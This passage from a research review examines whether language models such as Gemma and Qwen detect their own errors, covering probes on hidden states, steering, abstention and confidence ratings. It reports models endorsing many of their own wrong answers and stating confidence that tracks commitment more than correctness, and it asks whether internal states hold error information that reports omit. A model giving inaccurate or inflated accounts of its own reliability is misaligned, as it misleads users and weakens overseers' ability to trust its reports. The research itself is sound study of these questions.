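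c = −ln(share right / share wrong) / d′ = −ln(0.756 / 0.244) / 1.67 ≈ −0.68

Even this verifier would endorse about 44% of the wrong answers. Gemma's criterion favored "yes" more than this verifier's, but a large share of the errors Gemma missed would still be missed with the best possible criterion, because its d′ is limited.

Kumaran and colleagues' second-order argument, that a purely first-order system cannot conclude that it was wrong, holds only when there are two possible answers. A trivia question has many, so a model that gives its top answer a probability of only 0.2 could correctly judge that answer to be probably wrong without any second process.

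Better evidence comes from the wrong answers alone. Among these, token log-probability predicted which ones Gemma would reject about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.48 in one analysis and 0.53 in another. Stated confidence scored 0.74 and 0.70. Something other than token probability leads Gemma to reject some of its errors and also lowers its confidence rating.

### Checking its own errors and other people's

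Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers that it had not produced. For 1,929 of the questions, the researchers had GPT-4o write three kinds of wrong answer, which they presented as a candidate's:

| Answer shown | Wrong answers endorsed | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 |
| Plausible alternative | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 |
| Related but clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 |
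| Unrelated | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 |

Gemma's own wrong answers all belong to questions it failed, while most of the invented ones belong to questions it had answered correctly. Knowing the right answer makes it easy to reject a wrong one, so the result does not show that Gemma favors its own work.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Verification Mirage*. They had six small open models answer questions about medical images, then had each model judge wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judging model had written it.

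The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average, close to Gemma's rate on trivia. When Jin and colleagues had them answer again without seeing their first answer, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases. In the second-order model, this corresponds to a high correlation ρ between the information behind the choice and the information behind the evaluation, so whatever misled a language model the first time usually misleads it again when it checks. However, the experiment measured only behavior, and questions about images may differ from trivia in this respect.

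### What the post-answer state predicts

Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the post-answer state from the verification prompt, recorded before the request for a verdict. They compared the probes with the best combination of behavioral measures, such as token log-probability, stated confidence and, for the last two rows below, how strongly Gemma had favored Y over N. They repeated most of this with Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives AUROCs:

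| What the probe predicts | Gemma, behavior | Gemma, state | Qwen, behavior | Qwen, state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict, all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 | 0.860 | 0.961 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 | 0.646 | 0.917 |
| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 | | |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 0.475 | 0.614 | 0.575 | 0.679 |

Qwen behaved much like Gemma but was less lenient. It endorsed 95% of its right answers and 50.4% of its wrong ones, for a d′ of 1.63 and a criterion of −0.83.

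The second row is the most striking because its answers were all wrong, yet the state at the line break almost perfectly separated those Gemma was about to reject from those it was about to endorse. (The study's plot of the probe's scores for these answers gives a lower AUROC of 0.892.) So the verdict was largely settled before the model processed the request for one.

The researchers estimated how well Gemma knew each answer by sampling 20 attempts at the question. The post-answer state still improved predictions after they controlled for this estimate, which is evidence that the state doesn't only reflect difficulty. For predicting whether Gemma would change its answer, the AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.958. The researchers also note that the verdict probe and a probe for this measure of knowledge had almost perpendicular weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.007. This is weaker support than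 it seems, because two such probes can still make similar predictions. In the same study, a probe trained to predict verdicts about pairs of sentences predicted Gemma's trivia verdicts with an AUROC of 0.934, although its weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with those of the trivia probe.

That successful transfer suggests that part of the signal is general. Transfer in the other direction failed, as the trivia probe scored only 0.587 on the sentence pairs.

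The last row matters most for the claim that the state contains knowledge the model does not express. When Gemma decided to change a wrong answer, its stated confidence and the strength of its verdict could not predict whether the new answer would be right, but the post-answer state could, slightly. Its AUROC of 0.614 on 856 answers is reliably above chance (p < 0.01), but it means ranking a successful correction above a failed one about six times in ten. A classifier using only word frequencies and the lengths of the question and answer scored 0.585 at predicting whether second answers were right, though not necessarily on the same trials.

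The probe did better on the sentence pairs, where the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. It predicted successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.862, against 0.512 for behavioral measures. A model that drops a wrong label on this task has only two others to choose from. The probe also did better on GPT-4o's wrong answers, scoring between 0.81 and 0.86. But Gemma had originally answered most of those questions correctly, so the probe may have been detecting whether Gemma knew the answer rather than whether it had evaluated the one it was shown.

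For Qwen, the study's main text compares 0.774 with a behavioral baseline of 0.568 for correcting wrong answers in general. In the appendix, that baseline is 0.719, which reduces the advantage from 0.206 to 0.055.

### Restoring and removing the state

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers repeated their interventions with 1,000 trivia questions. They first corrupted the answer in the verification prompt. Then they restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer at a time, and measured how well the model could again tell its right answers from its wrong ones:

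| Condition | Gemma, d′ | Qwen, d′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 1.17 | 1.44 |
| Answer corrupted | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Last answer token restored | 1.23 (layer 15) | 1.19 (layer 10) |
| Line break restored | 0.89 (layer 30) | 1.25 (layer 15) |
| Last prompt token restored | 1.25 (layer 35) | 1.45 (layer 19) |

The share of Gemma's error detection that the line break recovered is

(0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09) ≈ 74%

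and the same calculation for Qwen gives about 70%. Restoring the token right after the line break recovered nothing. The best layers get later from the answer to the line break to the end of the prompt, the same order as for confidence ratings.

When the answer was corrupted, Gemma could barely tell its errors from its correct answers, but Qwen kept more than half of its d′ even though it could no longer see its answer. Kumaran and colleagues think Qwen could still judge the difficulty from the intact question. If so, the difficulty objection partly holds for Qwen, the smaller model, because a good part of what looks like error detection is a judgment about the question.

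Restoring a hidden state restores everything in it, possibly including which answer the model gave, so later layers might then evaluate that answer from scratch. In the March study, swapping in states from unrelated questions shifted confidence ratings in the expected direction, which makes this explanation unlikely for those ratings. The April study did not include such a swap for verdicts.

However, Gemma can detect errors about as well without the post-answer state. When the researchers replaced only that state with an average, d′ changed by at most 0.06. Replacing the last answer token eliminated error detection in the early and middle layers, with d′ falling to −0.21 at layer 22. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 after the same replacement but only 0.31 when the researchers removed both states. They conclude that the two tokens hold copies of the same evaluation, so the model can do without one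 of them. Qwen showed the same pattern.

The last answer token is harder to interpret, because removing it removes part of the answer along with any evaluation of that answer. The line break is easier to interpret, but the interventions show only that it can supply the information for a verdict when the answer is missing and that it serves as a backup in some layers.

### Whether the model registered the errors it endorsed

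Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as "a partial, lossy readout of a richer internal signal". On this view, Gemma's internal evaluation contains more information about its accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. The probes' high AUROCs do not establish this, because no probe in the April study was trained to predict whether the first answer was correct. The probes were trained to predict Gemma's verdict, whether it would change its answer, and whether the second answer was right.

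If a model decided between Y and N by an internal coin toss just after each answer, a probe trained on the verdicts could detect the result of the toss and reach an AUROC of 1, even among wrong answers. Neither the probe nor the model would have any information about errors. Gemma's verdicts are clearly better than a coin toss, but the probe's score mainly predicts what the model will output. The score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct.

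The comparison with stated confidence is also uneven, because the confidence rating came from an earlier prompt, while the probe read the same prompt that produced the verdict. In the March study, Gemma's ratings of the same answers under two different prompts correlated at only 0.63, so no rating from another prompt could have predicted the verdict very closely. A verdict is also a report, so the state's success at predicting it shows that one report contains information the other lacks, but not that the model leaves information out of both.

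A probe can easily distinguish Gemma's states after wrong answers it endorsed from its states after wrong answers it rejected, which may count against concealment. If Gemma registered all its errors and reported only some, the two groups of states should be similar. In this respect the post-answer signal resembles the Pe in the eye-movement experiment, not the ERN, which was about as large after unreported errors as after reported ones.

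The second-order model raises the same doubt. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier worked example judges a choice to be an error whenever it is more likely wrong than right, and reports every such judgment. It flags only about 34% of errors, along with about 3% of correct choices. It judges the other two thirds of errors to be more likely right than wrong, so it has no detected error to leave out of its report. Gemma flagged 31% of its errors and about 1.5% of its correct answers. The match is partly luck, since the example's numbers were arbitrary, but the example shows that a model could miss most of its errors even if it reported every error it detected.

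Some endorsed errors seem to have left a trace of doubt. Gemma later changed 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed, and the post-answer state predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.867, against 0.556 for behavioral measures. Qwen changed 17.3% of the wrong answers it had endorsed but only 0.7% of the right ones. So a "yes" covered different degrees of commitment, which is what Kumaran and colleagues mean by a partial readout. The third prompt also gave the models another chance to work on the question, so some changes may reflect new reasoning, or questions for which they had several plausible answers.

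That accounts for about 330 of Gemma's 1,764 errors. Gemma rejected another 540 at the second prompt. It endorsed and then kept the remaining 900 or so, about half of the total, and nothing in the April study indicates that it registered these as errors.

A researcher could test this by training a probe to predict correctness using only answers that the model had endorsed, and comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. If the probe did well, the post-answer state would contain evidence of errors that the verdict left out. The nearest available result covers all answers, not just endorsed ones. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a probe on the post-answer state of the newer Gemma 4 31B predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.66, compared with 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later stand by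 its answer.

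## Whether the model uses the signal

An error signal that a model never reports could still guide what it does next, or it could do nothing at all. A model's next move depends on some directions in its hidden state and not on others. Suppose the move depends on u · h, where u is a set of weights inside the model, while a probe reads w · h. Adding a multiple of the probe's direction changes what the model responds to by

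u · (h + αw) − u · h = α (u · w)

If u and w are perpendicular, the change is zero and the model behaves as before. The probe may still predict errors very well, because w · h can correlate with their actual cause.

Changing a hidden state is therefore a stronger test than reading it, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out. Researchers can add a direction to the hidden state or subtract one while the model writes (steering), replace a hidden state with one from another run (patching), or switch off part of the model (ablation). Any large disturbance can alter the output, so *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compares steering along a probe's direction with steering along random ones.

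A lack of effect also means little unless the intervention works. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) first tested whether steering could change a model's answer at the point where the model states it. Steering changed none of 400 answers, so the paper called the test uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about causes.

### Four attempts to use the probe

Yuan and colleagues tried to improve the reasoning of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B in four ways. First, they subtracted the error direction during generation:

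h′ = h − α (h · ŵ) ŵ

The vector ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. Setting α = 1 removes the hidden state's component along ŵ, while α = 8 reverses that component and makes it seven times as large. The strongest setting, α = 8, raised the 7B model's accuracy from 60% to 64%, the largest gain in the experiment, but lowered the 3B model's from 53% to 47%. Weaker settings raised accuracy by at most 3 points. Differences this small are hard to tell from chance on a few hundred problems.

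They also had the models attempt each problem 12 times and used the probe to choose the answer:

| Method of choosing | 3B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest probe score | 62% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect choice | 88% | 91% |

For the 3B model, the probe achieved about 19% of the possible improvement over a random choice, (62 − 56) / (88 − 56), while majority vote achieved 59%. For the 7B model, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. The probe's results fit the earlier within-question comparison. All 12 answers are to the same problem, so a probe that mostly measures difficulty is of little help in choosing among them.

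Next, they asked the models to review their solutions and correct any errors. Reviewing every solution lowered both models' scores by 3 points. Reviewing only the wrong ones, as if a perfect error detector had flagged them, raised both scores by 1 point, so the 3B model fixed about one in 40 of its wrong answers and the 7B model about one in 30.

Finally, they took problems that a model had solved on some attempts and failed on others, and blended hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt:

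h′ = (1 − α) h_wrong + α h_correct

An equal blend reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero and the 7B model's from 33% to 7%.

### What the failures establish

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can be used to detect errors but not to correct them. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion.

Choosing among finished answers and asking for a review do not change the model's hidden states, so these tests cannot show whether the model uses the signal. They test only whether someone outside the model can benefit from the probe. The review test could also show little improvement, since even a perfect alarm gained only 1 point. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it, and an alarm helps only with detection.

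Better correction methods gain more from the same kind of error flag. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models wrote their reasoning as separate thoughts, identified the faulty one and tried again from the last correct thought. When a perfect verifier flagged wrong answers, this method gave a self-correction lift of 15–31%. The models and problems differ from those in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a poor retry method could explain much of the failure in that experiment.

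The patching result has a different weakness. Two traces usually have different words at the same position, so blending their states mixes conflicting information about what to write next. Yuan and colleagues report that the output became incoherent, so the patch cannot test whether the error signal causes anything. Replacing the 3B model's states completely did less damage than the equal blend, leaving accuracy at 35%, which would be odd if accuracy depended on how much "correctness" the patch supplied.

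A gentler version, which only subtracted the error direction, left the 3B model at 65% and raised the 7B model from 33% to 47%. All of the 7B percentages in this experiment are consistent with a set of 15 problems, so the increase may be from five solved problems to seven. That would make it weak evidence against the paper's conclusion.

That leaves steering, where it is unclear what result to expect. If a model used the error signal to catch its mistakes, subtracting the signal should make accuracy worse, and strengthening it might help. Yuan and colleagues report only how subtraction affected accuracy. They do not report the effect of strengthening the signal, or whether subtracting it made the model more confident or less likely to recheck its work. Their results show that subtracting the signal is not a reliable way to fix reasoning, but the model may still use it for something else.

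In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) searched more thoroughly for a direction that improves reasoning. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters on an arithmetic game in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. A program can check exactly whether the target is still reachable from each position. By the end of a trace, probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94.

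The researchers constructed directions in three ways, including directly optimizing a vector to make correct answers more likely. None consistently improved the results. In their tests on the model's attention heads, which carry information between tokens, the best setting fixed five of 256 puzzles and made three correct ones wrong. Steering did change how long the model searched and how often it backtracked. A fixed vector contains no information about which numbers to combine in a particular puzzle, so it could help only by improving the model's search in general.

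Kirin also could not improve answers by steering, and *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) cites an earlier study in which probe directions detected signs of hallucination but did not correct it.

### Declining to answer

A model that cannot correct an answer might still use a signal to withhold it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

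GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence, measured as the probability it gave its chosen answer in a first round where it could not abstain, predicted which questions it would decline to answer. Confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty or other question features. The same general pattern held for Gemma 3 27B and for larger models from DeepSeek and Qwen. In all four models, stated confidence improved the prediction further, even though it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probability did.

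The researchers tested for a causal effect by steering Gemma along a direction built from 50 questions it had answered correctly. The direction contrasted questions where Gemma strongly preferred answering to abstaining with questions where it only slightly preferred answering. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of new questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

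Gemma's behavior depends on something along this direction, but that may not be confidence alone. Because the researchers defined the direction by how much Gemma preferred answering to abstaining, it may partly encode a tendency to pick the fifth option. In their statistical analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering. But Gemma always gives its most probable option, so it abstains exactly when abstaining is more probable than any answer. The shift in confidence is therefore almost the same thing as the change in choice it is meant to explain.

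The first-round results avoid this problem, but they are correlational. The experiments on Gemma's post-answer state add causal evidence, since replacing that state with states from unrelated questions changed the model's confidence ratings.

Kumaran and colleagues also told models to answer only if they were more than T percent confident. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

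T₅₀ = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

For a confidence of 80%, this gives a threshold of about 46%, so GPT-4o often abstained even when its confidence was well above the required level. The instructions changed how readily it abstained, much as a change of criterion would, but it did not follow them exactly.

A model can abstain because its confidence is low, without any separate information that its answer would be wrong. A probe on Gemma's hidden state just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for the answer's probability. After the researchers accounted for both measures of confidence, the remaining information about correctness predicted abstention no better than chance (0.51). So they found no sign that Gemma abstains because of information about errors beyond its confidence. But the hidden state contained very little such information,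 and Gemma had not yet given an answer in which it could detect a mistake.

Abstaining was also an inefficient way to remove errors. GPT-4o declined to answer more than half of the questions, yet its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it answered.

### A check that comes too early

A model can compute the right answer and still fail to use it when checking a wrong one. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found this in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They inserted errors into solutions to simple word problems (for example, "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples") and tested whether the models called the solutions valid.

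The models detected many of these errors when the two numbers disagreed, but usually missed them when the same wrong number appeared in both places. A model had to reject the wrong solution and accept a correct one to score on a problem, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did both on only 12% of problems. Yet all four models always predicted the correct sum when they had to complete the equation themselves.

The researchers traced which parts of the models affected the verdict and found attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the two numbers. These heads check whether the solution is consistent, not whether the sum is right. A probe could read the correct sum only in higher layers. Each layer can use earlier tokens only as they are represented at that same depth, so a check in the middle layers cannot use a sum that appears in higher layers, even later in the text.

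Bertolazzi and colleagues took the hidden state from layer 22, which contained the result, and added it at layer 1 of the next token. Qwen's accuracy on the consistent errors rose by about 81 points. The information could therefore improve the verdict, but it normally arrived too late. However, the researchers wrote these errors themselves, and they tested only single-digit sums in small models. They suggest, but do not show, that larger models fail for the same reason.

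In other cases, a model does use its check. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on a similar number game by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. After each attempt, the model wrote either "this works" or "not" followed by the target number. When three of its 576 attention heads were switched off, the model almost always rejected correct solutions and kept searching.

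These heads attend to the target number in the prompt, so the check is a comparison with a known answer, which most reasoning problems do not supply. The experiment also shows what the model needs to recognize a success, but not what it needs to notice a mistake. Before this training, the model had a similar check spread over more heads. Disabling the same three heads only partly disrupted that check, while disabling 33 stopped it almost completely.

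### What reasoning training changes

If a model computes the right result too late for its internal check, writing the result down would help, because the model then processes it again from the first layer. Reasoning models often do this when they write "wait" and go back over their work.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of this habit in a reasoning model made by further training Llama 3.1 8B. They fed the reasoning model's traces to the original Llama and averaged its hidden states at points shortly before the text backtracked. From this average they subtracted Llama's overall average state, which gave them a direction linked to upcoming backtracking.

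Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the original Llama never caused backtracking. The original model already represented something that precedes backtracking, and the reasoning model learned during training to act on it.

It is less clear that the direction is an error signal. It was present through much of the text, including where the model did not backtrack, and was sometimes absent where the model did. Random noise also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often, though the direction had a much larger effect. Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model and think the direction is one of several that contribute to backtracking.

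Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested directly whether models act on errors. He placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own response, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. For example, the text might say that 1 + 1 is 3. His measure of the gap is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its "own" error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

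Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, so the models recovered from errors in their own response only about a third as often. They had the knowledge to correct these errors but did not use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. In the following table, each number is the share of inserted errors from which a model recovered when the error appeared in its own response:

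| Model without reasoning | No prompt | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

So reasoning models act on inserted errors that similar models leave alone, and the single word "Wait" produces most of the same improvement. But every example contained an error, so these results do not show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

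Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In several datasets used to train ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however". The typical example contains 30 of these words in one dataset of reasoning traces and 170 in another. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such traces reduced its blind spot by 76%, although most of the tests were about mathematics and almost none of the traces were.

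He also found a direction in the hidden states that separates text in the user's message from text in the model's response. When he shifted the hidden states along this direction so that the model would treat its error as the user's, it corrected more errors. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the hidden state along this direction, so it must work in another way.

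### Inserted errors and the model's own

Models can also recover from a mistake without visibly correcting it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) began the reasoning of four models (4 to 32 billion parameters) with an arithmetic mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6. In one case, the model carried the mistake through its reasoning and concluded $20, but then gave the correct final answer, $18. The three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family recovered this way on 55–78% of grade-school problems and openly corrected the error on less than 6%.

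The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question or made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above", which makes it less likely that the model ignored its reasoning and solved the problem again.

They then averaged the hidden states over correct final answers that followed faulty reasoning and subtracted the average for correct final answers that followed sound reasoning. Adding this "critique vector" raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. We would expect this pattern if the model uses the signal, and it is the opposite of what we would see if removing an error signal fixed the reasoning.

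Adding the vector raised the share of mistakes the models found in other people's solutions by about 5 percentage points on one test. It sometimes also made Qwen3-4B reject more correct solutions, so part of the gain may come from a greater tendency to call any solution wrong.

On problems with no inserted errors, adding the vector usually changed accuracy by only a few points, and a few scores fell slightly. Qwen3-4B gained the most on grade-school problems, rising from 57.7% to 62.9%. But the same model solved 96% of such problems without steering elsewhere in the study, so something other than its reasoning may have limited its score in this test.

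The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. Wrong reasoning led to a right answer in at most 1.9% of ordinary problems. Phan and colleagues call this the recovery rate, but it includes problems where the reasoning was correct and needed no recovery, which were the majority. Among the grade-school problems where the reasoning ended up wrong, the rate was between 5% and 11%. That is still very low, although it leaves out any mistakes the models corrected before they finished reasoning.

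Tsui found something similar for models without reasoning training. He took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them.

One likely reason for this contrast is that the model did not make the inserted error, so it will probably get a different result if it works through the step again. It tends not to correct its own errors when it rechecks them, as in the earlier experiment on medical images. Experiments with inserted errors can therefore show that a model is able to act on an error signal, but they probably overstate how often it does so when the mistake is its own.

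## Why stated confidence leaves the signal out, and whether training can add it

A probe can often separate a model's wrong answers from its right ones when the model's stated confidence barely does. Researchers have offered three explanations. Stated confidence may measure something other than correctness, such as how ready the model is to stand by its answer. Some parts of the network may raise stated confidence whatever the answer is. Or training may have rewarded confident wording. These explanations can all be true at once, since training could have produced the parts that raise stated confidence.

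Training can also test whether a model's hidden states contain a usable error signal that its reports leave out. If they do, a modest amount of training should teach the model to report it, and the improvement should carry over to new kinds of question. But a model's reports could also improve because it learns which questions it tends to get wrong, without using any information about the particular answer.

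### Ratings that predict commitment better than correctness

In June 2026, Kumaran tested whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. A model answered a question and then, in a separate prompt, rated how likely its answer was to be correct, on the same ten-step scale as in the earlier experiments on confidence ratings. It then saw the answer again and chose whether to commit, which would show the answer to an imaginary user, or abstain, which would tell the user "I don't know". The design comes from experiments in which rats made a choice based on a smell and then decided whether to wait for a reward or give up.

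For comparison, Kumaran used the probability that the model gave to the option it chose, after rescaling it with a temperature T fitted on other questions:

confidence = e^(ℓ_chosen/T) / Σ e^(ℓᵢ/T)

Here ℓᵢ is the log-probability of option i. Four models without reasoning answered short factual questions with four options (SimpleQA) and hard science questions with ten (MMLU-Pro). The table gives the AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones:

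| Model | SimpleQA, rating | SimpleQA, log-probability | MMLU-Pro, rating | MMLU-Pro, log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

A scale from 0 to 100 did not help much. On MMLU-Pro, more than 98% of Gemma 4's ratings were 100.

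The ratings predicted the later decision much better than they predicted correctness. Kumaran measured the difference as

gap = AUROC for abstaining − AUROC for correctness

The gap for the ten-step ratings ranged from 0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.13, while the median for log-probability was only 0.02. Four reasoning models showed a similar gap for their ratings, with a median of 0.16. In those models, however, log-probability no longer clearly predicted correctness better than the ratings, which did better in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over the whole trace, so the probability of the final answer token reflects little of it.

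Every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points.

### What a threshold produces on its own

A gap like this can appear even if the ratings measure only correctness. Suppose a model gives 300 answers, 100 each at a stated confidence of 90%, 60% and 30%, and the answers in each group are right exactly that often. The model abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%.

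| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | Commit |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | Commit |
| 30% | 30 | 70 | Abstain |

Confidence predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. It predicts correctness less well, because some confident answers are wrong and some doubtful ones are right. There are 180 × 120 = 21,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 14,100 of them, and 5,400 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.78. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.22, even though this model's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

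Kumaran recognizes this rival account and tests it by removing from each rating whatever the log-probability can predict:

rating = α + β × (log-probability confidence) + ε

Kumaran argues that if a rating were just a noisy readout of the evidence for the answer, the part that log-probabilities don't explain (ε) would be noise and predict nothing. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, ε predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 but predicted correctness at about chance (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed the ratings from the log-probabilities, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Kumaran concludes that ratings contain a component tied to commitment that is separate from the evidence for the answer.

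The analysis does not exclude the simpler possibility that the model misjudges how likely its answer is to be right, then uses the same flawed estimate for both its rating and its decision whether to abstain. Errors in that estimate would be unrelated to correctness but would affect both the rating and the decision, so ε would predict abstention but not correctness, as Kumaran found. The residual test rules out noise that enters only when the model writes its rating, but it can't distinguish readiness to commit from a poor estimate of correctness used for both. Kumaran partly accepts this, writing that a subjective estimate can still count as confidence when it matches the truth badly.

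The steering test shows that the ratings and the decision have something in common inside the model. Kumaran built a confidence direction for Gemma 4 from its high-rated and low-rated correct answers, as in the earlier work on Gemma 3, but then removed the part that it shared with a similar direction for log-probability:

w_only = w_rating − (w_rating · ŵ_log) ŵ_log

Gemma 4 normally abstained on about 15% of the questions. It abstained more often when Kumaran pushed its hidden state toward low confidence along w_only as it decided whether to answer. Pushing toward high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. The part of the log-probability direction that was unrelated to ratings also shifted the decision, so the decision depends on more than what the ratings express.

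The probe that weakly predicted correctness from Gemma 4's post-answer state did no better than a combination of the model's two ratings and its log-probability. In Gemma 3, the probe scored 0.64 and the combination 0.59. On these questions, then, the post-answer state contained very little information about correctness for the ratings to leave out. It contained far more about whether the model would commit. A probe for that decision beat the combination by about 0.12 AUROC in Gemma 4 and by nearly 0.30 in Gemma 3. The models answered these short questions without reasoning, so the results could differ for a long reasoning trace with a mistake in the middle.

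### Components that raise the rating

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce high ratings. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They did not wait for the number itself, but read the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens:

L = (average logit of high ratings) − (average logit of low ratings)

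The high ratings were six numbers from 70 to 99, and the low ones were six numbers from 0 to 30. A large L means the model is about to state high confidence.

For each question a model had answered wrongly, the researchers replaced its answer in the prompt with the correct one and changed nothing else. They selected the cases in which the model was confident in its wrong answer and much less confident in the correct one. By comparing the model's activations on the two prompts, they estimated how much each connection between components contributed to L.

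The most important components were mainly in the middle and later layers, and most recurred across three sets of questions. In Qwen they were mostly MLP blocks, which process each token separately, while in Llama they included two attention heads. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 1% of the total, removed 74–79% of L.

To see what these components respond to, the researchers tried other replacement answers with Qwen. One question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect".

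| Replacement | Example | Average change in L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Every replacement lowered confidence by a similar amount, and the ten most important components were largely the same each time. Confidence depended on whether the model had given the answer, and the answer's correctness made almost no difference. This fits the experiment on medical images, in which models were much more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves.

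However, the finding applies to a selected group of errors. The researchers had chosen cases in which the truth made the model less confident, so the model favored its own mistake in every case. In cases where the truth made the model more confident, the ten most important components were all different. The same model therefore has components that favor the right answer on some questions, and the overconfidence components may dominate only on others. The test with four replacements also covered only one model and one dataset.

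Zhao and colleagues then weakened the overconfidence components by subtracting a direction from the ten most important ones. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between rating and accuracy across groups of answers with similar ratings. On one set of questions, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. This is good evidence that the components inflate ratings.

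But ratings can have a low ECE without separating errors from correct answers. If a model is right 20% of the time and rates every answer at 20%, its ECE is zero, but its ratings are useless for finding errors. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the rating and the outcome, also penalizes ratings that fail to separate the two. For Llama, replacing the components' activity with an average gave the lowest ECE, 0.018, but a Brier score of 0.161. Milder steering gave an ECE of 0.063 and a better Brier score of 0.146. The stronger intervention brought the average rating closer to the model's actual accuracy but lost some information about which answers were right. A standard statistical correction, applied only to the finished ratings, reached an ECE of 0.008.

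These components can therefore explain why the ratings are too high on average. They do less to explain why the ratings vary so little with correctness, which is what matters for an unreported error signal.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

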